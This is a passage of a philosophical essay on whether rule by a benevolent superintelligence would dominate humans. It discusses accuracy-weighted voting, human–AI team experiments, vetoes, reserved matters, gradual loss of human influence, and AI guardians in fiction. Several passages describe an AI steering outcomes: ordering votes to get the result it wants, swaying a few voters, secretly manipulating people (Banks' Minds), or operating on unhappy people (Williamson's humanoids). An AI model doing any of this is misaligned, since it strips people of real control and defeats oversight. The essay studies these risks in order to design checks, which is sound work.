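Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and suggested that many people share his "cosmic authority problem". God would also be easier to trust than an AI, on an account that Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. On this account, God's goodness follows from knowing everything and being free from irrational influences, so God could not turn bad, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on engineering that might fail. This makes an AI more dangerous than God, but it does not support Sparrow's claim that domination would be a disaster even without the danger.

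Luck himself rejects the premise that people should want freedom, at least unlimited freedom. He imagines a future in which technology has made humans rich and decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. If their AI cannot act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks it is plainly better for the AI to stop them, even though it then dominates humanity.

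He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have under a ruler who could interfere but would do so only when it was right. Preventing an injustice would not always justify interfering, because the loss of freedom also counts. The ruler should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

His story shows that humans should not be free to wipe out everyone else, which a republican can accept. A law against murder restrains citizens without dominating them if they control the law. In the story, humanity as a whole supports the attack, so no human court would prevent it. But the aliens have a stake in the decision too, and a power that answered to both sides could stop the war without being arbitrary. The AI would also need only enough power to disable the warships, so the story does not justify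 giving it power over where Rosa lives or what she reads.

Luck also draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. Removing that power completely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy, so she asks parents to provide the least dominating upbringing they can. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Under Gheaus's standard, an AI that ruled adults would still have to give up every power it did not need. If people could manage with less supervision once they understood more, it would also have to help them learn. Luck is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

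### Dependence, purpose and safety

Some people would welcome the arrangement. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet". A more serious reason to accept it is that dependence is a normal part of a good life. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre criticized moral philosophers for writing as if people were always healthy adults. Everyone starts life as a helpless infant, most people are sometimes ill, and many become frail. MacIntyre thought that people flourish in networks of giving and receiving, and that admitting one's dependence is a virtue. Kittay's account of caring for her daughter similarly shows that a good life does not require independence.

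But a person can depend on someone without being dominated by them. A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on her surgeon, yet he has to answer to his hospital and the courts if he abuses her. Nobody could hold a superintelligence to account like this. MacIntyre also thought that children need care so that they can become independent reasoners, and that people who receive care should later give it, often to someone else. People living under an AI could still care for one another, but if the AI needed nothing from them, they could not care for it in return.

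Another reason to accept permanent inequality is that a life can be rich without influence over history. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world in which technology has solved every practical problem and human work is no longer needed. He thinks people could still have pleasure, absorbing experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and purposes they set for themselves. For example, a climber who could take a helicopter to the summit may still want to walk. Some purposes might even require a particular person to fulfill them, such as a daughter keeping a promise to her dead mother.

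Someone who has spent her life fighting a disease might still feel useless after an AI cured it, and equality with the AI would not bring her purpose back, because a cure has to be found only once, whoever finds it. Losing a share in decisions is a different loss, though most people today have almost no influence over history and many of them live well. But they often have some protection against the people who run their country. Bostrom's list of good things does not replace that protection, because people could have everything on the list and still need the AI's permission to enjoy it.

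People might also choose safety over control. Suppose that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of destroying itself if it keeps control and a 2 per cent chance under the AI. Someone who puts no value on a ruined future should accept the AI if she thinks life under it would be more than 0.80 / 0.98, or about 82 per cent, as good as life in control. If humans could reduce their own risk to 5 per cent by other means, the figure would rise to 97 per cent, so the choice depends heavily on whether such means exist. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see this as "threat rather than promise". Their agreement would also bind their descendants, who would have had no say in it.

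A permanent ruler has a long time to change. If the AI had a one in 1,000 chance each year that it would stop caring about people, the risk would be about 8 per cent over an 80-year life and about 63 per cent over 1,000 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The yearly risk might fall if the AI became more stable with age, but people would need good evidence of that before accepting an arrangement they could never undo.

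They would also need evidence that it ruled well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people must be able to judge the authority's results but don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of rule by AI. But a superintelligence would change the world so much that it would be hard to tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to command. For example, a doctor may know what a patient needs but have no right to force it on her.

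### Whether uplift would end domination

Making people more capable would not free them if the AI could undo the change. If it can switch off Rosa's implant, it can take away every choice that depends on the implant. It can also interfere with what she is able to think, whereas before the operation it could interfere only with what she did.

The method of uplift also matters. In his reply to Persson and Savulescu, Sparrow argues that teaching treats the learner as a moral equal, because the teacher owes her reasons and she can argue back. A drug that changes her motives works whether or not she sees a reason for the change, so he says that whoever gives it treats her as an object. Sparrow was writing about moral enhancement imposed on other people, and he accepts that people who alter themselves may gain autonomy. If Rosa asks for an implant, understands it and controls it, the AI has not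 imposed anything on her. If only the AI understands how it works, her position is closer to that of the person given the drug.

Uplift could also give people new masters. Suppose the AI enhances 100 people in a town of 10,000, and each of them can now outwit any ordinary neighbour in business, court or politics. Together they might become strong enough to restrain the AI and free themselves from its rule, but the other 9,900 people would then depend on the goodwill of the 100.

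This outcome is not inevitable. Pettit points out that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes keep rich people from abusing their power, and they might restrain enhanced people too. He also argues that a group dominates someone only if its members know they would support one another. In his example, the hostile racists in a café dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows the others would join in. The 100 would therefore become much more dangerous once they knew they could rely on one another. They would also be natural persons, so they could make their neighbours inferiors in Kolodny's sense even if the AI could not.

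### The kind of parity that freedom requires

Sparrow says people cannot have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they will not be its equals. This sounds like a demand for equal ability, which the republican theory does not require. Pettit asks for adequate and equal security in people's basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with. A frail man can look a boxer in the eye if they both know the police would stop the boxer from hitting him.

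Equal ability would not be enough either, because someone as intelligent as the AI could still have no say in what it does. Being able to follow and check its decisions matters more, since people who cannot tell when the AI has wronged them do not know when to object. But being able to check its decisions does not by itself let people stop the AI from wronging them.

Sparrow's argument therefore requires humans to have equal standing with the AI, backed by real power and enough understanding to use it. Rost says that a right to override the AI is worthless if nobody could exercise it in practice. The police can protect the frail man from the boxer because together they are stronger than the boxer, but no human force would be stronger than the AI. When officials have too much power, republicans recommend replacing them or changing their institution. Rost argues that this remedy does not apply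 when the domination comes from the gap in ability. He thinks philosophers need a new theory of what it could mean to contest the decisions of a far more capable ruler.

*The Veto Variable* notes that an unlimited veto would give humans arbitrary power over the AI, because they could overrule it at any time and for any reason. If the AI were the kind of being that has a claim to freedom, this too would be wrong under the republican theory.

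No route to growth could give people equal standing with the AI on its own, because each makes people more capable without taking any power away from the AI. Teaching is the hardest to take back and could help people judge the AI's decisions, but it would not let them enforce their judgment. Implants leave people far behind the AI and give whoever maintains the devices power over their users. Emulation might give people equal ability, but they would still be at the mercy of whoever owned the computers. If someone can limit a superintelligence's power, people could be free alongside it even if it remained far more capable. If nobody can, people can avoid domination only by not building one, and Sparrow thinks they should reconsider AI research altogether.

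## How humans could share decisions without equal minds

Suppose the AI's designers give the people of Rosa's valley a vote on the reservoir equal to the AI's. The residents would then have the equal standing that republicans want for them. But the AI knows far more about water than they do. If they outvote it, several cities may run short of water because of a mistake the AI would not have made, so the residents' share in the decision has to be worth that risk.

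### Weighting votes by accuracy

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how a group should count votes if it cares only about being right. They consider a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, where both answers are equally likely beforehand and voters make their mistakes independently. The most accurate rule gives each voter the weight

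ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the voter is right. A human who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time gets 4.6. Eleven humans who all disagree with the AI would still lose, but twelve would win. The number depends on how accurate each side is:

| Each human is right | AI right 99% of the time | AI right 99.9% | AI right 99.9999% |
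|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 12 people | 18 people | 35 people |
| 70% | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 10 |

This rule leaves humans with no influence in a small group. On a panel of three ordinary people and the AI, the people have about a fifth of the total weight, but they lose even when all three agree. The rule favours humans when the group is large, since a simple majority vote among about 130 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be right about as often as the AI.

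That result depends on people making different mistakes. If the same false report misleads everyone on one question in ten, the majority can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many people vote. The majority's weight is then at most ln 9, or about 2.2, so the AI outweighs all of humanity. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgments are linked as a bloc with a single weight. Voters who had all asked the same AI for advice would be close to a single bloc. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may also be linked because both rely on the same literature and data.

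Using the formula also requires knowing how often each voter is right. A weather forecaster has a track record, but nobody has one for predictions about the next thousand years. Some questions, such as how much a village's history is worth, may have no correct answer.

### Being right and being in charge

Even a perfectly accurate AI would need more than its accuracy to justify ruling. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for rule by the wise: political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, and those who know should rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) rejects only the last of these claims. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Unlike patients, who usually agree to their treatment, most people have never agreed to their government.

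Estlund thinks that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes views such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. Even if the pope knew God's will, he says, that would not give a government the right to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine. An AI would have a similar problem, because its benevolence is so hard to prove that a reasonable person could doubt it, even if she was wrong.

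Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough either. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since no one can influence the result, but few people would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, but he would owe the verdict little respect if juries decided at random. By this standard, a procedure that includes humans can be less accurate than the AI, as long as it does better than chance and better than any other procedure that reasonable people could accept.

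Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's view that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He needs to show only that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that experts deserve power. This is persuasive for technical decisions such as the thickness of a dam wall, because people living below the dam could reasonably object to their neighbours deciding it by a show of hands. But it gives no reason to hand the decision to a ruler whom nobody can remove. Estlund himself accepts, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that there can be legitimate bosses. People could appoint the AI to design dams, as they appoint engineers now, and keep the power to dismiss it.

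### Choosing ends and finding means

Humans could choose the goals and the AI could work out how to achieve them, which would use the strengths of both. People also set the goals in Licklider's partnership. Rosa's neighbours might decide that the cities must have enough water and that no village should disappear if another solution is affordable, and the AI would work out what to build.

But deciding how to reach a goal often involves deciding which goals matter more. A higher dam wall stores more water but floods more houses. The AI also decides which options people can choose from. If it offers only three sites for a reservoir, people can't vote to use less water instead.

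It could even control the result by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose three equal groups rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Reservoir | Desalination | Rationing |
| Group 2 | Desalination | Rationing | Reservoir |
| Group 3 | Rationing | Reservoir | Desalination |

Suppose two thirds of voters prefer a reservoir to desalination, two thirds prefer desalination to rationing, and two thirds prefer rationing to the reservoir. If they first vote between desalination and rationing, desalination wins and then loses to the reservoir. If they first vote between the reservoir and desalination, the reservoir wins and then loses to rationing. An AI that wanted the reservoir could get it by putting the vote between desalination and rationing first, without lying or changing any votes.

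People could prevent this by having an independent human body set the order and wording of the votes and letting any large enough group of citizens add an option. They would still depend on the AI's estimates of what people would give up under each option. Choosing goals therefore gives people a real share in decisions only if they also control the agenda and can check the estimates.

### Proofs that nobody can read

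Mathematicians can already use computers to check work that is beyond them. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, referees spent years on his proof and could not certify all of it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. Hales turned to computers. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

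Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author, who may be an AI, writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This checking takes no cleverness, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he had found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish. The organization that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Several versions of the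 checker's kernel exist in different programming languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, because an AI could define a term slightly wrongly and prove something trivial. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that AI-written Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody has yet done those tests systematically. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, mathematicians confirmed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with checkers they had built themselves, but they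 disagree about whether it answers the original question.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified by the proof checker Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He is right that a verified proof does not give him understanding. But anyone who doubts the checker can write another one, which is much more than citizens can usually do when they doubt an official.

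Most political decisions have no such checker. A program could confirm that the AI's calculations for the dam follow from its assumptions about rainfall, but not that those assumptions are right, and no one could write "a fair price for a drowned village" in Lean without first settling what is fair. A program could still check some parts of government's work, such as whether a budget adds up, whether votes were counted correctly, or whether a plan breaks a precisely written limit. People who wanted to check an AI's government could therefore insist on precise limits wherever possible.

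### When people have the last word

Experiments on people working with AI show that human involvement can worsen results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

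The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the studies used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
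| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Giving people the final decision on the hotel reviews led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, but it returned in their latest analysis, which covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the human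 checks on them were small, but the pattern matches the earlier study, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

People and AI can both contribute more if they do different parts of the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate sub-tasks, though other differences between the studies might explain this. Feedback may help too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the original analysis included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. When people got explanations from the AI without this feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination tended to do better than either alone, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.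 Rosa could get such feedback on next week's water demand, but not on a dam whose effects will take fifty years to appear.

These experiments measure accuracy on tasks that researchers chose, with an AI that was not trying to deceive anyone, so they cannot measure the value of a human veto if the AI turns out to be a keeper. They do suggest that people should not use their share of power to correct the AI case by case on matters it handles better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions whose results people can evaluate. It finds that when the AI is already stronger, human contributions have repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

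### Support instead of a guardian

Many countries once took away the legal rights of adults with severe cognitive disabilities and let guardians decide for them. Article 12 of the UN's disability convention, adopted in 2006, instead recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means the power to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognizes. In the UN's *General comment no. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention wrote that an impairment must never be grounds for denying someone this capacity.

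The committee wants countries to replace guardians with supported decision-making. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words, visit the flat with the person and help her tell the landlord what she wants, but she decides whether to sign. If nobody can find out what she wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her wishes, not their own view of her interests. The committee was still telling governments to abolish guardianship in 2025 (International Disability Alliance, 2025), and few if any have done so completely. Critics worry about cases where a person's wishes are unclear, put her in danger, or result from pressure by someone else.

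Article 12 strongly supports the idea that standing need not depend on ability. If a woman who cannot read a contract keeps the right to decide where she lives, humans should not lose that right because an AI understands housing better. But human supporters answer to courts and can be replaced. An AI that explained its own reservoir plan to Rosa would be both her supporter and the other party to the dispute, so she would need help from someone with no stake in the plan, perhaps a separate AI that her community controlled.

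In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extend this approach to animals. They argue that dogs, cows and other domesticated animals should be co-citizens, because humans brought them into a shared society. The animals can show what they want to people who know them well, and those people can speak for them in politics. A dog has some influence this way, but it cannot replace its representative or tell whether that person is honest. Humans under an AI could do both, at least to some extent, so they should have more than a representative the AI appoints.

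Donaldson and Kymlicka treat wild animals differently, as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. They argue that humans should mostly stay out of these communities' affairs, even where humans could manage them better. People might want an AI to stay out of some parts of their lives in the same way.

### Four constitutional devices

Vetoing a plan requires less of people than making one, since they only have to recognize a plan they don't want. But if they review every plan, they may block many good ones. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are bad, and a human board judges each one correctly 60 per cent of the time. The board would block 6 bad plans and 396 good ones, which is worthwhile only if letting a bad plan through does more than 66 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That might be true for flooding a valley or dismantling a planet, but not for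 repainting a bridge, so vetoes are better suited to actions that nobody can undo.

Giving everyone a veto would not work either. If each of 1,000 people had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a plan, almost no plan would pass. Shapley and Grofman suggest requiring a special majority when a group has reason in advance to prefer one option, so an irreversible plan might need the approval of two thirds of a board. Even then, a veto cannot make the AI act. If the AI let the old pipes decay until only the reservoir could save the cities, people could still reject the reservoir, but they would have no good choice left.

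Reserved matters are subjects that humans decide by themselves. The term comes from the United Kingdom, where the parliament in London keeps control of subjects such as defence while Scotland decides many others. Humans might reserve criminal punishment, family life, changes to the constitution and the extent of the AI's own powers. The AI could advise on these subjects but not make the decisions. This arrangement works best where there is no correct answer, because the AI's accuracy then gives it no advantage. Its weakness is that subjects overlap. An AI that controlled only the water supply could decide which towns grew and which emptied, and so affect almost everything humans had reserved. A human court would have to settle disputes about the boundary.

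If an AI's power has an expiry date, the AI loses it unless people renew it, whereas a veto works only if people notice a problem and act. But renewal can become a habit. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, and then made 14 of them permanent. It would be even harder to refuse renewal to an AI that ran the food supply, as Minsky's comparison suggests. People could make refusal more realistic by letting powers expire one district or service at a time, and by regularly running each service without the AI so that they remembered how.

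Referendums let everyone take part, and large numbers can make up for individual mistakes if people think independently. Yudkowsky expected even an AI guided by CEV to switch to direct voting eventually. But people have little time to study public questions. Someone who spent an hour a week on them, and needed five hours for each, could study about ten a year. The AI could also change the result by influencing a few voters. Changing the minds of 3 voters in 100 would reverse a 52 to 48 vote. Referendums are most useful for a few broad questions about ends, such as whether to keep the valley inhabited, with human institutions controlling the wording and the count.

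### Losing influence without a takeover

All four devices could formally remain in place after they had stopped working. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them. Citizens pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Oil-rich states that need little tax from their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, paid most of the taxes and ran the police, every government might become less responsive in the same way, even if no AI seized power or wanted it.

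Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Oversight boards would still meet, but they might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing. Competition would make this reliance on AI hard to stop, because a country that insisted on human officials could fall behind one that used AI instead. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

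*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress slowed, institutions would have more time to adapt. Norway is also a partial counterexample because it remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country. This suggests that people should secure a share in decisions while the government still needs them, though they may still lose it if the government stops needing them altogether.

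A single benevolent superintelligence could stop the competition between countries, which would remove one cause of the decline in human influence, but it would not make people necessary again. To keep their influence, people would need to control something the AI needs. For example, its computers might run only while several independent human institutions kept renewing their permission, and human engineers might operate the dams and power stations. These limits would have to apply to every powerful AI, because one that needed nobody's permission could outgrow the rest. The limits would also make some services slower and worse, and people would have to keep accepting this for generations, even if the AI never gave them a reason to refuse permission.

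## The test applied to guardians in fiction

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so the most detailed accounts of such a life are in fiction. For more than a century, writers have imagined machines as carers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a vast Machine feeds them and treats their illnesses, and parents' duties end at birth. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, remarks that mechanical carers are central to how people have pictured their technological future.

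An invented case can show that a position is coherent. If a novelist can coherently describe a kind ruler whose subjects never grow, then kindness and stagnation are at least compatible, but the story can't show what real systems will do, because the author decides how everyone behaves. *Stories*, the introduction to a collection of AI fiction on LessWrong, recommends fiction for a different reason, that it "forces concreteness" about the future and how people or AIs would experience it.

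Stories are also good practice for the uplift test because authors often reveal what a guardian wants, while the characters have to guess. A reader can judge the guardian by its conduct and then check that judgment against what the author reveals. The same four questions are useful for each story: who grows, who decides, what people grow toward, and what the guardian gives up.

### Who decides in the Culture

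The Culture appears in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes it as a civilization formed from seven or eight humanoid species. Its people have no money and no need to work, and superintelligent Minds run the starships and most of the artificial worlds.

Humans and machines formally have equal standing in the Culture. Anyone can propose a referendum on any issue, and everyone affected has one vote. This gives citizens the control over the agenda that Rosa's neighbours would need. But a Mind or another machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. For almost all of the Culture's history, its AIs have been designed by other AIs, so human voters don't choose their rulers' aims either. Jacobs writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*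 (The New Atlantis, 2009) that the Minds govern the worlds where citizens live.

Humans have even less influence on a starship, which does not need them. Banks describes their status there as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

In the novels, some Minds also act without asking anyone. In *The Player of Games* (1988), agents of the Culture manoeuvre its best game player into a tournament that they expect to bring down a cruel empire, and he learns only later how they used him. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provokes a war. Both plots target brutal regimes, so the Minds may have been right, but citizens could not vote on the plans because they did not know about them.

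The Minds do accept some limits. In *Excession*, other Minds despise a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, although any of them could do the same. The Culture also stays in the physical universe, although it could "Sublime", or leave matter behind for a state of pure energy. In a 2010 interview that Roberts (2014) published, Banks explained that the Culture had put this off to do good, and described Subliming as "ultimately being a selfish act". The Minds therefore give up something for others, but mainly to help less fortunate civilizations, not to help their own citizens grow.

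### Why few citizens become something greater

Culture citizens are born significantly, though not immensely, more intelligent than their basic human inheritance would make them, and their education continues until they die. Some go much further, choosing biological immortality or having their personalities transcribed into AIs. Banks does not say how capable the transcribed people become, and no central human character in the novels turns into a Mind. At the end of *Excession*, one man gets the body of an alien he admires, which makes him very different but no closer to a Mind's level.

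Most people live for three and a half to four centuries and then die. Banks treats this partly as a fashion. In earlier eras people connected themselves to machines or altered their genes much more heavily, and he expects the present taste for a more traditional human life to pass. People may also feel less need to become more capable because they are not competing for anything. Banks says in the interview that they make art for their own enjoyment, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better.

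People in the Culture may also feel some pressure to accept death. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not speaking to offenders or not inviting them to parties. Banks says that pretending death is not natural counts as bad manners. Nothing in the Culture is compulsory, but someone who wanted a thousand years to grow might face her friends' disapproval.

A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed another explanation. Many civilizations in the novels Sublime once they can, and those who want to become something greater may leave before they can influence anyone else. The people who remain would then mostly be those who like being human, and a survey of them would underestimate how many had wanted to grow.

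The Minds could be good stewards under any of these explanations, and a carer is not at fault for not enhancing people who do not want to be enhanced. But the Minds also help run the society in which those people form their preferences. A keeper that wanted docile humans could leave the same offer of enhancement open and raise each generation to find accepting it slightly embarrassing.

An observer could learn more from the few who accept. Banks gives the Culture a population of about thirty trillion. If they were all humans who died at 400, about 75 billion would die each year. If one in a million of those people chose to become a Mind instead of dying, there would be 75,000 new Minds of human origin every year. Other citizens could ask them whether the offer was genuine, whether they had kept their old attachments, and whether the older Minds treated them as equals. If some humans had asked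 to become Minds but nobody could find any who had become one, the offer would probably be false.

In *Consider Phlebas*, Fal 'Ngeestra is one of a few dozen people, among trillions, whose judgment on some questions is about as good as a Mind's. The Minds consult her and evidently do not object to a human matching them at something. But she was born with this talent, so her case does not show that they would help anyone else acquire it.

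### Protection that forbids growth

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge has built robots called humanoids to prevent another war like the one his earlier discoveries made possible. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take this so literally that people may no longer drive, use sharp tools or do research in laboratories. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Sledge tries to stop them and fails, and they operate on him too. He wakes up believing that he never invented them. The main character, Underhill, has seen what happens to unhappy people, so he insists that he is happy.

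The uplift test gives its clearest result here. Underhill wants to go on running his own life, and the humanoids would give up almost nothing by letting him. Some of what they forbid is dangerous, but the danger of a tool like scissors is too small to justify keeping an adult from learning carpentry. The case therefore meets all four conditions for counting withheld growth against a carer.

The humanoids sincerely pursue the one purpose Sledge gave them and have no others, so they are not secretly serving themselves. They fail the test because that purpose does not include human growth, just as an AI would fail if its designers left growth out of its instructions. An observer who applied the test correctly would reject their rule for that reason.

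The humanoids also show that people's reports of their own happiness can prove little. An inspector who interviewed Sledge after his operation would hear only praise for the humanoids. This is a milder form of Agar's worry about the body snatchers, because the humanoids do want people to be content but find surgery easier than giving them something to do.

### Growth for someone else's purposes

The guardians in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) are the Overlords, aliens who end war and poverty on Earth but forbid humans to travel to the stars. Some people fear that comfort is stifling art and science, so they start an island colony called New Athens to preserve both. After about a century, children all over the world begin to develop mental powers that their parents cannot understand. They stop responding to their families, merge into a single being and join the Overmind, a vast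 intelligence that the Overlords serve. The Earth disappears as they leave, and no other humans survive.

The Overlords cannot follow them. Karellen, their leader on Earth, compares his people to midwives who cannot have children. The Overlords came partly because humans had begun to study these powers without guidance, which might have produced something dangerous to other worlds. This danger would be a serious reason for delay, but the Overlords keep it secret for most of their rule, and humans cannot inspect the evidence or appeal.

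The novel is a strong counterexample to the idea that only a caring guardian would help its wards grow. The children go far beyond the Overlords, so a test of ability alone would rate the Overlords higher than any other guardian here. But the Overmind is collecting minds for itself. Nobody asks the parents, and the children are too young to choose and afterwards seem to care about hardly anything they once loved. On many views of what it takes to survive such a change, the Overlords have replaced humanity's children rather than helped them grow up.

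David Brin's Uplift novels, which began with *Sundiver* (1980), make the guardian's motive explicit. In his galaxy, older species called patrons raise animals to intelligence by genetic engineering. Patrons gain prestige from every species they uplift, and each new species owes its patron 100,000 years of service, or 4,000 generations at 25 years each. The animals cannot agree to this arrangement in advance, and the individuals who serve under it will not live to see it end.

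These patrons help others grow because they benefit from it. Outside institutions supervise their system. Unlike the League of Nations mandates, it has a fixed term, but that term is ten thousand times as long as Italy's trusteeship in Somalia. A patron could meet all its obligations without caring about its clients.

Humans in the novels uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins before meeting the rest of the galaxy, and treat them better than most patrons treat their clients. In *Startide Rising* (1983), a dolphin commands a starship whose crew includes humans, even though dolphins are still adapting to their new minds. In *The Uplift War* (1987), chimpanzees gain standing in public life, but human-led boards decide which of them may have children, and how many. Whether humans pass the test therefore depends on whether a client's public standing counts for more than control over its own reproduction.

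### Successors who leave people behind

Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000) has no guardian in the usual sense. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. (Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for a 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.) Enhanced people called metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them by digital neural transfer, a direct link between minds that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists read rough translations, take metahuman devices apart to see how they work, and observe metahuman laboratories with instruments.

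The human scientists sometimes succeed. Recent experiments have confirmed one team's reading of a ten-year-old metahuman publication on genetics. But the portable detector the scientists use to study a metahuman particle collider is itself a metahuman device that they don't fully understand. Humans who check an AI's work with tools the AI has made would be in the same position.

Adults cannot become metahumans, because the gene therapy must be given before an embryo's brain begins to form neurons. Parents can choose it for a child, but they must then either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child away from it, which for a metahuman is a terrible deprivation. Almost nobody takes this offer any more. Parents refuse it because they would lose their children, so its unpopularity is weak evidence about whether a metahuman life is good.

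The editor imagines a different therapy that would let people upgrade their own minds gradually. It "might not even occur to metahumans" to look for one, and the editor considers this reason enough for humans to keep doing research. The metahumans are not hostile, and in an economy of abundance they have no need to compete with humans. They might not have looked for the therapy because they haven't noticed that anyone wants it. Under the test, this would count against them only if they had taken on the care of ordinary humans, because a carer ought to find out what people want.

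### A parent in no hurry

The AI narrator of a short story on LessWrong calls people its children and says it wants them to grow into themselves. It believes it could manipulate them, without their noticing, into becoming masters of the reachable universe as fast as possible. It refuses because this would take away present people's power to choose in order to benefit the people they might become. It says humans will eventually be mature enough to make real decisions about their future.

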